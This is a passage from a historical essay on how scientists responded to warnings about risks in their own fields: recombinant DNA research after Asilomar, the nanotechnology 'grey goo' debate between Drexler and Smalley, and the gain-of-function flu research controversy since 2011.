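The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules. The permanent guidelines followed in June 1976 and required two kinds of barrier. How strict each had to be depended on the experiment.

Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. Researchers followed standard good practice at P1, the lowest of its four levels. P3 laboratories had to keep their air pressure below that outside so that air would flow in, and at P4 people passed through airlocks and showered when they left. Biological containment, which Brenner had championed at Asilomar, meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. The first level, EK1, called for K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to cripple the strain genetically until only about one bacterium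 in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. EK3 required proof of this from feeding the bacteria to animals, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Some biologists pushed for stricter rules on their own field. When the NIH committee circulated a draft in the summer of 1975, nearly 50 biologists signed a letter complaining that it diluted the standards agreed at Asilomar. The committee produced a stricter version in December, as Peterson (2010) records in the chronology to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. If the field had cared only about appearing safe, its members would have had little reason to complain in public that the rules were too weak.

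Enforcement depended on the NIH, which funded most of the research and could withdraw its grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Berg says that they did so more faithfully than universities, because their neighbours would otherwise have picketed them. Yi reports at least one failure, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Stanford had justified its patent partly as a way to control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence that the patent had that effect.

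### Cambridge and Congress

Maxine Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". She argued that a law would be inflexible, whereas scientists could expect the rules to change as they learned more. The NIH has revised its guidelines nearly 30 times, which supports her argument. But biologists now had to defend the guidelines both against people who thought them too weak and against colleagues who found them a nuisance.

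The first public fight was over Harvard's plans in Cambridge, Massachusetts. At the city council's hearing that summer, Singer and the biologist Mark Ptashne spoke for the research, and three other scientists, Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, spoke against it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. Singer assured the councillors that the NIH guidelines were effective. The council still imposed a three-month ban, extended it to six, and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In February 1977 the city let the research go ahead under an ordinance that added local requirements and a biohazards committee.

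The activist group Science for the People was pleased that experts were disagreeing publicly. Its article *Dealing With Experts* declared that "social control of science is a live issue". Many molecular biologists feared such control. Berg later wrote that researchers had been afraid a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes this remark when it describes the moratorium as an exercise in building trust.

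Congress came closest to legislating in 1977. Berg, who spent much of his time there, remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted he understood none of the science but called it the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. In July, *Science* printed a resolution against restrictive laws, signed by 173 people at that year's Gordon Conference. Participants at the 1973 conference had started the controversy by asking for an inquiry. In September, a committee of the American Society for Microbiology issued nine principles that it wanted any law to follow. Singer and other prominent researchers testified against the bills, and none passed.

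The change of tone is clearest in David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter. Arguing against regulation in 1977, he wrote that "no one has demonstrated, on the basis of fact, that any hazard" existed, and predicted that a costly bureaucracy would only delay medicines such as insulin. Although he and his co-signers had treated the same lack of evidence as a reason to stop in 1974, he now treated it as a reason to carry on, and the burden of proof had moved from the researchers to their critics.

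Two quotations don't justify calling this hypocrisy. A scientist can consistently support a pause of a few months and oppose a permanent law, because the law would do more damage and be harder to undo. Three years of experiments had also passed without a known accident, though the new argument still came just when the field needed it.

Berg himself gave a less flattering explanation of why the bills died, telling an interviewer that the reason was "money." He believed that once people saw the technique would create an industry, banning it looked self-defeating. He cited the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares. The company was founded in 1976, so its promise may well have swayed Congress, but it did not sell shares to the public until 1980, after the bills had failed. Berg probably conflated the two periods. His general point is more believable than these details, because he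 had no obvious reason to credit investors with a victory his colleagues had worked for.

Local laws proved less damaging than biologists had feared. Between 1977 and 1981, five cities and two states adopted rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that in Greater Boston such rules made it possible for commercial biotechnology to operate, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. If that is right, many of the lobbyists overestimated how much outside control would hurt them, and scientists can misjudge threats to their field as badly as the public misjudges the dangers of their experiments.

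### How much the evidence had changed

In June 1977, invited specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 carrying foreign DNA could not cause an epidemic. People who defend the retreat from the original warning usually cite this meeting as a major reason for it, because nearly everybody used K-12.

But some of the argument had already been made at Asilomar. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, and his colleague William Smith brought experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria, and one of the working groups had made similar calculations. According to Fredrickson, the discussion moved too fast for people to take them in, and much the same reasoning persuaded the field only two years later. A cynic would say that strict rules served biologists better than reassurance in 1975, when journalists and lawyers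 were in the room, and that reassurance served them better in 1977, when bills were before Congress.

Some of the scientists who knew most about gut bacteria had doubted the danger from the beginning, before there were any bills to defeat, which counts against the cynical view. Anderson attacked the 1974 letter as soon as it appeared. He also had a personal stake, because a word missing from the version in *Nature* had made it look as if the moratorium covered his own long-running research. Not all specialists agreed with him. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, answered the same letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, and gave up some of his own experiments.

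The Falmouth conclusion was also narrower than people often took it to be. It concerned one weakened strain of one bacterium, and did not show that experiments with viruses or hardier microbes were safe. The NIH had planned a direct test using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, but in 1977 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to block it, and the court did not allow it to proceed until late 1978. Krimsky maintains that the few such experiments the NIH sponsored left some of the central questions unanswered. The absence of accidents was informative, but only to a degree, because laboratories had been doing the permitted experiments under containment and had mostly not done the ones that people feared most.

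Watson had turned against the moratorium long before Falmouth. When he said so at Asilomar, Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the past six months. In a later interview he recalled being depressed that nobody could tell him when his laboratory could start its experiments. "For a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science," he said. In 1979 he wrote that he would not "spend a penny" looking for diseases created by recombinant DNA. That may have been sensible for someone who already thought the danger negligible, but it meant he would not fund the research that could have changed his mind again.

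The NIH relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1978 it loosened some containment requirements and gave a third of the seats on an enlarged advisory committee to non-scientists. From January 1980 most experiments needed only the lowest containment level, P1. In September 1981 the committee recommended turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, and by 1982 very few of the original controls remained.

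Berg and Singer present this as the plan from the start, with strict rules at first and looser ones as scientists learned more. Wright compares British and American policy up to 1982 in *Molecular Politics* and sees a contest between corporations, scientists and other interest groups for control of a valuable technology. She does not accept that the policy simply followed the facts, because much was still uncertain when officials dismantled the controls. Krimsky similarly argues that the Asilomar scientists were guessing at the risks, and that experts' values and interests affect their guesses.

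The timing does little to settle whether evidence or politics drove the relaxation, because the NIH acted after both the Falmouth meeting and Congress's loss of interest. It relaxed the rules 18 months after Falmouth, partly because it had to prepare an environmental impact statement and hold a public meeting first. Berg most often cites the hundreds of millions of experiments done without a documented harm to public health. They strongly support his view that the technique is safe, but most were done after the rules had gone, so they cannot have persuaded anyone in 1978. Most likely, biologists had real grounds for lowering their estimates of the risk, and their interests made them more willing to accept those grounds as sufficient.

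### Whether the precautions made anyone safer

Grace investigated whether Asilomar had reduced a real danger, to inform current efforts to prepare for risks from AI. It probably had not, because there turned out to be hardly any danger to reduce. Berg recalled that his committee members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. The warning was not a mistake just because the danger proved small, since even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause, though most such pauses will look unnecessary afterwards. Scientists still disagree about whether the biologists of 1975 should have known better.

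Grace then asks what the precautions would have achieved if the fears had been correct. Suppose dangerous organisms would escape about once a month, and careful procedures halve the chance of an escape in any given month. The procedures would prevent half the stomach aches if the organisms caused only those, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they would delay the destruction by about a month. The guidelines were better suited to a moderate danger than to the catastrophes that had made headlines.

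One of the barriers was also weaker than it seemed, so it reassured people more than it should have. Researchers had usually removed a gene their bacteria needed to make some nutrient, assuming the bacteria would starve outside the laboratory. Decades later, Church and his colleagues showed that such bacteria could survive on what leaked out of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, as would happen in sewers and intestines.

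The guidelines' clearest benefit, which had little to do with recombinant DNA, was that they made biochemists learn safer lab habits. They had been sucking up cultures by mouth through glass tubes and pouring gallons of live bacteria down the sink, to the horror of colleagues who had worked with dangerous microbes. The new habits also protected biochemists from natural pathogens.

Grace is unsure whether the same people would have stopped if the experiments had looked seriously dangerous. They did forbid a few experiments outright, and everyone had observed the moratorium. But some participants believed on principle that nobody should restrict science, and many badly wanted to get back to work. The biologists produced the guidelines because they wanted to show that they could govern themselves, and that motive would have been much less help if governing themselves had meant closing down their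 field.

### A model and its critics

"First and foremost, we gained the public's trust," Berg wrote in 2004. By then Asilomar had become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves responsibly. Some of its veterans invoked it when they called for a ban on editing the genes of human embryos. AI researchers chose the same conference centre in 2009 for a meeting about their field's long-term risks, and Baltimore has suggested something like Asilomar for deciding which influenza studies journals should publish.

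Critics have objected from the start to who made the decisions. During the conference, members of Science for the People circulated an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Yi counts both Krimsky and the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut among those who fault the conference for treating a moral and social question as a technical one. The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the complaint. An essay posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American organization, calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent and argues that such self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

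Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted if the biologists had said nothing or had invited more people in. Cambridge banned the research 17 months after the conference, despite the trust that Berg describes. But Congress never passed a law, and it might have if outsiders had discovered the hazards first and accused the scientists of concealing them.

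The experience may also have made biologists less willing to warn the next time. In the 1980s Paul Chapin, an official at the National Science Foundation, said that many of them were so embittered by what followed Asilomar that they swore never to take such an open position again. His colleague reported that Singer would not touch another question of public policy for a hundred years. But in 1995 she wrote with Berg that scientists had benefited in the long run from having been forthright.

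## Rejecting an alarming scenario that threatened funding: nanotechnology, 1986 to 2004

The most famous warning about nanotechnology concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were warning about experiments that they and their colleagues were ready to do. By the time the nanotechnology warning frightened the public, most people who called themselves nanotechnologists were not working on such machines.

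### Assemblers and grey goo

The assemblers that Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* were robots about the size of bacteria. They could work very fast because their parts would travel only tiny distances, and their products would be exact because molecules of one kind are all alike. But a single robot of that size could never make anything large enough to use, so Drexler proposed that the first assemblers build more assemblers. After 40 doublings, one assembler would become about a trillion.

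The same doubling made assemblers dangerous. One could spread out of control if it carried full instructions for copying itself, had no built-in limit, and could move around and feed on living matter. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that Joy later quoted in Wired (2000). People came to call this scenario grey goo.

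In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had expected readers to be so taken with clean energy and cures for cancer that they would ignore the risks. Joy's experience suggests Drexler was right to worry. Joy read the book in the 1980s and found it calming, but when he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

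The warning did Drexler's field little harm in 1986 because the field hardly existed. It had no federal programme to lose, and few careers depended on it. The model in the second section predicts that researchers will speak most freely under these conditions.

### How other scientists took over the word

A scientist at the University of Tokyo invented the term "nanotechnology" in 1974, according to a timeline in Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. Drexler used it for assemblers and what they might build. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists later applied it to almost any deliberate engineering of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, such as the particles in some sunscreens. (A human hair is at least 60,000 nanometres wide.)

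Smalley, one of these chemists, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had been "the trigger event" for his work in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated American federal spending on the field since 2001.

U.S. government spending on nanotechnology grew quickly. The National Science Foundation spent $85 million on it in 1999 and $150 million in 2001, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The National Nanotechnology Initiative reports that spending across all agencies was $464 million in 2001 and that the government requested $982 million for 2005. Part of the early growth came from agencies reclassifying research they already funded. Researchers relabeled their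 work too. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) observed that scientists of all sorts had happily put the "nanotech" label on grant proposals when governments were enthusiastic about it.

The initiative's supporters promised "the next industrial revolution". A 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis, sympathetic to Drexler, argued that Congress was paying for Drexler's vision and would never have spent so much on better sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. It quoted a Texas congressman who looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". If the commentary is right, the chemists received some of their funding because of an idea that now embarrassed them.

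Drexler had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion, but the public still knew both kinds of research as nanotechnology. Physics World warned its readers not to expect outsiders to tell the different kinds apart, however unfair that was to a physicist working on electronics. According to Tirole's theory, this is when members of a group have the most reason to care what the others do and say.

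### Joy's essay and Crichton's novel

Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an unlikely critic of technology. In his April 2000 essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Self-replication made this worse, he argued, because one laboratory accident might be enough. He thought these dangers had received too little attention, partly because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers".

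Years earlier, conversations with physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he came to think that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. But molecular electronics uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, which is much simpler than building a machine that can copy itself. Chemists therefore had good reason to object to Joy's inference, regardless of any concern about their funding.

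Crichton's *Prey*, in which swarms of intelligent nanorobots hunt people, followed in November 2002. The next April, Congress heard from Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist who directed a centre that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. She called the novel "science fiction, not science fact", and said the "public relations nightmare" it might cause frightened her as much as nanobots might frighten some lay people (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Stanley Williams, who directed quantum science research at Hewlett-Packard, went further, saying that "getting the public against nanotechnology is the biggest danger we face in this field" (Physics Today, *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems*, 2004).

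### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley first answered the alarm in a statement for a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, reprinted the statement in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. Smalley called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", arguing that assembling complex molecules is far subtler than their inventors realized. In the next paragraph he wrote that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and that the national initiative should go forward.

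In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, Richard Smalley argued that nanometer-scale robots would "never" arrive. When an assembler added an atom to a product, the surrounding atoms would all affect the reaction, so the assembler would have to control each of them with a separate finger. Fingers are themselves made of atoms, and so many would not fit into so small a space. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

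Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers and that Smalley was attacking a straw man. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without being held individually. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already guide reactions without fingers. He also told Smalley that "you apparently fear that my warnings of long-term dangers will hinder funding". He considered the fear misplaced because he had always argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative.

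Baum published the letter that December with three further replies. Smalley began by apologizing for any offence. He argued that guiding whole molecules would take even more fingers, since each contained several atoms to control. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry instead, but asked where Drexler's robot would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes also need water, he said, which rules out most of the materials that modern technology depends on.

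Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors and mechanical arms would press molecules together at chosen points, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed, citing calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, that well-chosen molecules would allow about a million steps a second with very few errors. If one combination gave the wrong product, engineers could try another. He again asked for an independent scientific review.

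In the last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of walking out of the room where they had been talking about "real chemistry". He conceded that an arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. For the right reaction, the atoms have to move along a particular path, and steering them takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, something very like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

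Richard Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Almost half of the students who wrote the 30 best essays took it for granted that nanobots could copy themselves, and most of the 30 found the prospect frightening. Smalley cited this as evidence that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children", and he asked other chemists to help put things right. He was no doubt concerned for the children, but he also had a professional reason to care, because he had told the government that nanotechnology could draw young people into science as nothing had since Sputnik.

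Baum noted in the introduction that Smalley's objections "go beyond the scientific" to the threat to public support. Talk of grey goo could turn voters against research even if assemblers were possible, so this objection does not depend on the chemistry.

Neither man won the argument over chemistry. Smalley's objection about fingers did not refute Drexler's design, which had no fingers, and his claim about water was too strong. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* points out that biochemists had shown in 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents, and that some work on vapours with no liquid present. But enzymes that work without water still can't make steel. Drexler's side had calculations for a few reactions, such as adding carbon to a diamond surface, but no working device. Smalley's best point was his doubt about how many reactions would work, which only experiments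 could have answered.

### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Scientists who worried about a backlash usually had genetically modified crops in mind. Phillips recalls that agricultural biotechnology had seemed unstoppable ten years earlier. Then European activists campaigned against it when the public was already shaken by mad cow disease. Opponents sabotaged research sites, consumers boycotted products, and newspapers wrote about "Franken-foods".

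One of the groups involved, the Winnipeg-based ETC Group, had now turned to nanotechnology. It had coined the name "terminator" for Monsanto's sterile seeds, and the outcry had led the company to drop its plans to sell them. In January 2003 the group called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research until scientists had agreed on safety procedures. Colvin told Congress that new technologies could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankruptcy, as she said the modified food industry had discovered. Smalley was less worried by the comparison and told Phillips, "We're not advising that you eat nanotech stuff."

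Arie Rip, a Dutch sociologist of science, examined this way of thinking in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006). He defined a folk theory as a general belief that people in a field act on without testing it systematically, such as the belief that every new technology goes from "wow" to "yuck". According to the physicist Richard Jones's summary, *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* (Soft Machines), Rip doubted that even genetically modified crops had followed this pattern, and thought nanotechnologists imagined far more public fear than researchers had measured. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia", and his clearest example was nanotechnologists' dread of a film of *Prey*.

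The little evidence available supported Rip. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, found practically no history of American public awareness of nanotechnology, let alone a public reaction. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, reports a survey in which people who knew *Prey* had more favourable views of nanotechnology than other people, though they were somewhat less willing to trust the industry's business leaders to control the risks. Their favourable views don't show that the novel improved anyone's opinion, since people who like technology may be more likely to read thrillers about it, but they are hard to reconcile with a wave of panic.

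Congress didn't panic either. In late 2003, after the essay, the novel and the call for a moratorium, it passed a law increasing spending on nanotechnology over several years. The public had barely heard of nanotechnology and did not need much reassuring, though supporters of the initiative might say their reassurance prevented a backlash, and nobody can rule that out.

Mody also thinks scientists misunderstood why people opposed genetically modified crops. Historians and sociologists trace the opposition largely to distrust of governments and corporations, and to a feeling that companies got the benefits while consumers and the environment bore the risks. If so, proving that nanotechnology was safe would not have prevented the same reaction, because people would still have asked who controlled it and who profited.

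### A risk that chemists could test

Colvin told Congress that nanobots were distracting people from "less exciting but more real issues", above all the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. A material can behave differently in very small pieces. Wearing a silver bracelet is harmless, for example, but eating nanoscale silver turns people's skin blue. Manufacturers were already putting nanoscale ceramics in sunscreen, and nobody knew whether this was safe.

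Colvin wanted toxicology to receive about 10 percent of nanotechnology spending, when it was receiving almost nothing. Her warning was also openly meant to protect the industry. She reminded the committee of asbestos and the insecticide DDT, and said that the "real losers" had been businesses that adopted new materials and later faced expensive claims. She spoke about slow damage despite the prediction in the second section that researchers would say little about it. Asbestos may explain why, since it causes disease decades after exposure and victims still traced their illness to the companies.

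Colvin's own results were not always reassuring. Chemists had expected fullerenes to be inert, but the particles were found in the brains of fish. Colvin told Physics Today that an industry that dumped fullerenes in a river would probably kill a lot of fish. Her group had also found a simple way to make them non-toxic. She said that being able to test whether a particle was toxic "does not threaten nanotechnology" but makes it "more powerful."

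Chemists found toxicity easier to accept as a risk than grey goo because they could measure it with methods they already used and could often reduce it. A bad result also reflected on only one particle or coating, not on the rest of the field. The research also produced grants and publications, including for Colvin's centre. Chemists had no experiments to run on grey goo, and the only sure protection against it was to stop before anyone built an assembler.

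Chemists had a good reason to study the toxicity of nanoparticles first, because the particles already existed and people were touching them. Their focus on toxicity does not mean that they invented the risk or cared about it only because it was convenient. But Mody notes that scientists favoured risks that science could investigate, while surveillance and job losses, which worried the public more, received less attention.

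Many of the scientists whom Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin interviewed in about 2005 saw no special risk in nanomaterials, and only one had read a scientific article on their toxicity. By 2007, however, a survey found nanoscientists more worried about such health effects than the public was. Williams rejected the alarm over particles, saying that they had "existed forever" and that people would not be here if particles were harmful simply by existing. That argument is weak, because nobody had claimed that all particles were harmful, and natural materials such as asbestos can be dangerous.

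The initiative also overstated its spending on safety, claiming $68 million for research on environmental, health and safety risks in 2006. According to Mody, an inventory by the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that this figure was $55 million too high, though it also left out $8 million of safety research. Concern for its reputation would have given the initiative more reason to overstate its spending, but careless bookkeeping could also explain the error, particularly since the initiative missed some research it could have counted.

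In July 2004 Britain's two leading scientific academies published a review for the government, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004). It said the field offered many benefits but needed public debate. It called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, and for regulation to control exposure to them. The academies therefore supported Colvin's priorities, but went beyond testing by proposing regulation.

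### Drexler gives up grey goo

Drexler had publicly changed his position a few weeks earlier. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in a paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-floating robots that copied themselves. Simple robot arms could work inside a larger factory, fed with purified materials. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

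In the paper, Drexler did not accept Smalley's chemical objections, and he still believed that molecular manufacturing was feasible and that runaway replicators broke no law of physics. But he now argued that an accident was very unlikely because nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that such replicators required. He thought the serious danger was that people would deliberately use the new factories to make weapons in huge quantities and start an arms race.

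This retreat also served Drexler's interests. He complained in Physics Today that young researchers were hearing that molecular manufacturing would threaten their careers, and grey goo was a large part of the field's bad reputation. He dropped the grey goo warning, which gave governments a reason to stop his research, but kept warning about weapons and competition between states, which gave them a reason to fund it. He also wrote that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than ten years before he called the idea an "obsolete distraction".

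But this does not make Drexler insincere, because he had reasons to change his mind before it became useful to do so. *Nanosystems* had described desktop factories in 1992, long before any public alarm. The Foresight Institute had also drawn up guidelines prohibiting artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Drexler did admit that he should have begun describing the factories sooner, and he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo".

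### Whether scientists rejected the scenario because it was wrong

The dates suggest that Smalley sincerely held his chemical objections and did not invent them to save the initiative. In November 1997, more than two years before Joy's essay, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* printed an interview in which a researcher, almost certainly Smalley, named "fat fingers and sticky fingers" as the two obstacles to assemblers. There was no public alarm to calm then, although Smalley had more reason to repeat his objections once people became afraid.

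His certainty is harder to explain by chemistry alone. His arguments showed that some designs would fail and that others were unproven, but not that no design could ever work. To calm the public, he could have said what Drexler said in 2004, that nobody would need to build a free-living replicator even if molecular manufacturing worked. By rejecting molecular manufacturing altogether, he also dismissed the possibility of new weapons. That risk didn't depend on replicators, and nobody had shown it to be far-fetched.

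Leading figures in the field were much stricter about speculative harms than about speculative benefits, which is better evidence of bias. Mihail Roco, who directed the national initiative, told Phillips that it was too early to discuss speculative risks because the field was still exploratory. A year later he told Physics Today that nanotechnology was "a real revolution". In the same article, Smalley imagined computers connected directly to the brain to aid memory. If nobody could foresee where the research would lead, there was reason to doubt the promises too. Colvin was an exception, and warned that inflated promises encouraged equally outlandish fears.

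The handling of Drexler's request for a review also suggests a concern for reputation. A version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Late in the process, Congress changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. If the group was confident that the idea was nonsense, it would normally have gained from an independent panel saying so. It may have feared that an official study would make the idea look respectable, but that fear would also be a concern about reputation. Because the lobbyists worked for companies, their request is weak evidence of what chemists wanted.

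Scientists most likely rejected grey goo both because they thought the idea was wrong and because it threatened their funding. They had honest grounds for doubt, but the threat made them more certain and more scornful than those grounds justified. They were probably right that grey goo was not a danger. But Drexler gave the best reason for thinking so, which was that nobody would have any use for a machine that could cause it. Other scientists had little reason to look for that argument once they had declared such machines impossible.

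The technical question is still only partly settled. Nobody has built an assembler, although Joy expected the necessary breakthrough by about 2020, or a machine that lives on plants and copies itself. Researchers can now make and break single chemical bonds with the tip of a microscope probe, so mechanical control of reactions is possible in some cases. But the process is slow and works for only a small range of reactions, which is still much closer to Smalley's "very, very short list" than to Drexler's factories.

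## Defending a contested research method: gain-of-function virology since 2011

Chemists could reject grey goo without giving up any research, because none of them was trying to build an assembler. Virologists who study how bird flu might start a human pandemic could not distance themselves from the danger so easily, because their disputed experiments test whether a virus can acquire a dangerous trait and succeed if it does. The molecular biologists of 1974 had also worried about their own research, but weakened bacteria and better laboratories resolved most of their concerns, and they soon went back to work. A virologist who conceded that nobody should make a pathogen more transmissible, even in the best laboratory, would have conceded that the research should end. In the second section's model, w, the harm that a warning does to the field, was the loss of the whole research programme.

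Few virologists did the riskiest gain-of-function work. Michael Imperiale, who advised the US government on the subject, estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do it, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Many other virologists defended this small group, though they could have disowned it as chemists disowned Drexler.

### The ferret studies and the decision to publish

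In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and pass on flu much as people do. The NIH had supported both studies. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and they hoped the answer would help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature.

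The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the papers for the government. The board first recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials found no practical way to share those details only with people who needed them, so in March 2012 they asked the board to choose between full publication and none. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, argued for publication. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

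The board had respectable reasons to change its mind. Both teams had revised their papers, and Imperiale, a board member, found the public health argument compelling. He told Undark that afterwards he sat down, exhausted, in an empty part of the airport and thought, "what if something bad does happen?"

The officials who made the case for publication had a stake in the decision. If the board had found the results too dangerous to print, people would have asked why the NIH had paid for the research. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got. According to The New Atlantis, David Relman, a microbiologist who also dissented, later argued that scientists should ask whether an experiment is too dangerous before they do it.

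While the board was deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause, on 20 January 2012, on research that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Berg's group had said a pause was needed because the danger was unknown, but the flu researchers assured the public that they had worked safely. They wrote of a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and said that scientists needed to "clearly explain the benefits" of the research and the precautions they took. The pause would give them time to do this at an international meeting, and give governments time to decide on policy.

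On this account, the main problem was public alarm. The statement is unusually open evidence of a wish to protect the field, though researchers who sincerely thought their work was safe would also have wanted to explain it. The pause also became more than a gesture, lasting until January 2013, and the next month the government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

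### Two statements in the summer of 2014

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that the experiments were safe or useful. Virologists had found that a particular mutation weakened a common flu strain in the laboratory, but the same mutation later helped the strain as it evolved outside the lab. Lipsitch concluded that laboratory findings about flu might mislead the health officials they were meant to help.

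Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated the danger from the records of American laboratories that handled tightly regulated pathogens. Staff there had caught four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.002 per laboratory per year. At that rate, the expected number of infections in ten laboratories over ten years is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. If one such infection in ten spread widely, the ten laboratories would have nearly a 2 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

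Prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the data and exaggerated the risk. Kawaoka added that the safer methods the two critics proposed could not replace his work, which had already shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Fouchier calculated in 2015 that, given his laboratory's special precautions, an accident of the kind Lipsitch feared would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. Almost nobody had done these experiments, so nobody could use accident records to judge whose assumptions were better. In such a case people can easily settle on the assumptions that suit them without noticing.

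In July 2014 Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to ask the government for a moratorium, while others thought that was too hostile to experiments. They called themselves the Cambridge Working Group and agreed on a two-paragraph statement asking researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Hundreds of scientists signed the statement. Reporters were paying attention because government laboratories had had accidents that summer and officials had just dismissed the longest-serving members of the advisory board.

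Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, announced a rival statement on a podcast sponsored by the American Society for Microbiology. He said its signatories would disagree "that we need a risk-benefit". He argued that because nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful, "you cannot tell scientists what to work on". His colleague Dickson Despommier wondered aloud whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science. The statement that Scientists for Science published was milder. Its signatories, also in the hundreds, expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for constructive debate.

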